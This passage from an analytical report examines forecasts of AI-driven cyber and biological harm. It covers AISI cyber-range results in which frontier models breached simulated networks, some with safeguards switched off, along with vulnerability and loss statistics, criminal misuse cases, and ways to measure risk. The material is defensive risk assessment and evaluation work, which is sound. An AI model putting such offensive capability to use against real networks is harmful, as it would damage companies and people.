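| | GPT-5.5, later test | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

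With ten runs, the results for the first two ranges are imprecise. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Twelve out of twelve is much firmer evidence, because a model with a true rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

The last range is also harder than the earlier ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to build it and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so results from them were weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

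According to Constantin, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use. SaferAI's lowest level of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend and could afford such a run, but might not have access to the model without its cyber safeguards, which the institute had switched off. The results therefore bear on estimates of risk before mitigations.

They also make one input to the estimate for all cybercrime out of date. Anterola and colleagues based their 60% success rate for attacks on large firms on a test that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. Replacing that rate with 100% would raise the added loss under public access by about 18%, from $67.9 billion to $79.9 billion a year. The loss would rise proportionally less than the success rate because most of the total comes from phishing and other crimes whose estimates do not depend on this test.

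The institute has underestimated the speed of progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, which is a nearly threefold increase in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is a nearly sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Forecasts of when attackers will gain a given ability therefore need updating more than once a year, even if forecasts of the resulting damage do not.

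### Vulnerabilities and exploitation

*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives VulnCheck's count as 100,222 on 13 November, compared with another tracker's total of 48,150 for all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but a constant share of a larger number is a larger number:

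2025: 1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670 exploited vulnerabilities

2026 to mid-November: 1.4% × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

The recorded number of exploited flaws has doubled, but part of the growth comes from more organisations being able to register vulnerabilities. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 new vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026 and 674 newly listed as exploited, some of which may date from earlier years. It advises against dividing one count by the other.

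The tracker's figures also suggest that, if the different counts are comparable, the number of new vulnerabilities rose from an average of about 7,200 a month through the end of August to about 17,000 a month after that. Attackers have had little time to use the flaws published in autumn, so the exploited share for 2026 may still rise.

So far, defenders seem to have gained more from AI in this area. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI currently helps people find flaws more than exploit them. But publishing a flaw protects users only once they install a fix. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, and these data are a reason to model both stronger and weaker defences.

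### Losses and criminal cases

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion for 2024 to nearly $21 billion for 2025. The full-year figure for 2026 is not yet available. It will allow a first check of the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, in which experts expected losses of $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

A figure near $31 billion would not show that AI was responsible. Anterola and colleagues' estimate of $67.9 billion is a 13.6% increase in worldwide cybercrime. If losses reported to the FBI rose in the same proportion from their 2024 level, the increase would be about $2.3 billion. Reported losses grew by more than $4 billion between 2024 and 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. An effect of the predicted size could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary growth.

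Individual cases show how criminals use AI but not how much they gain from it. In its September report, Anthropic describes a network of dating apps that ran more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks and reached at least 25,000 people. In another case, an espionage group linked to the Russian state automated much of its work and targeted more than 20 organisations. That case is another reason to doubt SaferAI's result that AI lowers expected losses from espionage.

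None of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the absence of cyberattack cases involving these models. It also calls the cases notable rather than typical, so they cannot support an estimate of total losses.

### The worm forecast for 2026

In their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked about worms that cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly attributed that much damage to a worm released that year. The forecast period ends on 31 December, but a reliable damage estimate could take much longer, since researchers still disagree about how much damage NotPetya caused in 2017.

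A year without such a worm would count only slightly against the higher forecasts. Halstead and Righetti's own inputs imply a 4.2% chance with no further AI progress, while the medians of four experts in the second wave imply 38%:

chance of a quiet year at 4.2% ÷ chance at 38% = 0.958 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.5

Someone who had found the two equally plausible would now give the lower one a probability of about 61%. The result is even weaker evidence about the experts' 41% forecast, which applied only if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to build elite tools and anyone could download that AI and use it without safeguards. The most capable models of 2026 are not available in that form, so these conditions have probably not been met.

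### What quiet years show about epidemics

A year without an epidemic provides almost no evidence about the yearly risk, because the estimated probabilities are so low. Each such year raises the odds that the risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5% by only about 1.2% (0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012). The table starts with even odds between the two estimates and assumes that the risk stays constant.

| Quiet years in a row | Chance if the risk is 0.3% | Chance if the risk is 1.5% | Resulting belief in 0.3% |
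|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 86.0% | 53.0% |
| 50 | 86.1% | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| 190 | 56.5% | 5.7% | 90.9% |

It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by a factor of five, as strongly as 133 years without one would favour the lower. AI is changing too quickly to wait that long, and the risk would not stay constant in the meantime.

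### Measures that would tell more

Laboratory trials give much faster answers because each participant provides a result. In the Active Site trial, four of 77 people succeeded, a result about 260,000 times as likely if the true success rate was 5% as if it was the 27% that forecasters predicted. Detecting smaller effects would take larger trials, with about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Counting the intermediate steps that participants complete could reduce that number.

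A count of serious attempts could measure intent, which trials cannot. Righetti's main inputs imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide start work on an epidemic weapon even without the better AI in his scenario. Using the lower rate in his appendix for people without a biology doctorate gives about 0.27. If authorities detected every attempt, the chance of a year with no attempts would be 7% under the first estimate and 77% under the second, so one such year would favor the second by a factor of about 11.

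Authorities probably miss many attempts and keep others secret. If they detected and disclosed one in ten, the same evidence would take ten years to collect, which is still far quicker than waiting for epidemics. Intent is also the input that changes Righetti's result most. Governments could help by publishing the number of plots each year without their details.

For ransomware, the number of successful attacks would be more useful than total losses. Multiplying SaferAI's inputs for small firms gives:

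no useful AI: 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% ≈ 130 successes a year

AI of late 2025: 12 × 215 × 11.0% ≈ 280

both benchmarks mastered: 18 × 250 × 14.1% ≈ 630

Those differences are large enough to show up in a consistent yearly count of this type of attack. The starting level could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so the trend would be a better test than the total. If the best models have moved from SaferAI's middle level to its highest and attackers can use them freely, the number of successful attacks should roughly double. If it doesn't, attackers may lack access to those models, or defences may have improved.

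Estimates that include safeguards need a different measure, the time a freely downloadable model takes to match a restricted one. AISI found that open models trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in later tests. It cautions that this lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Estimates based on restricted access would not apply to an open model that could complete Zero Energy, because it would give attackers that ability without any developer's safeguards.
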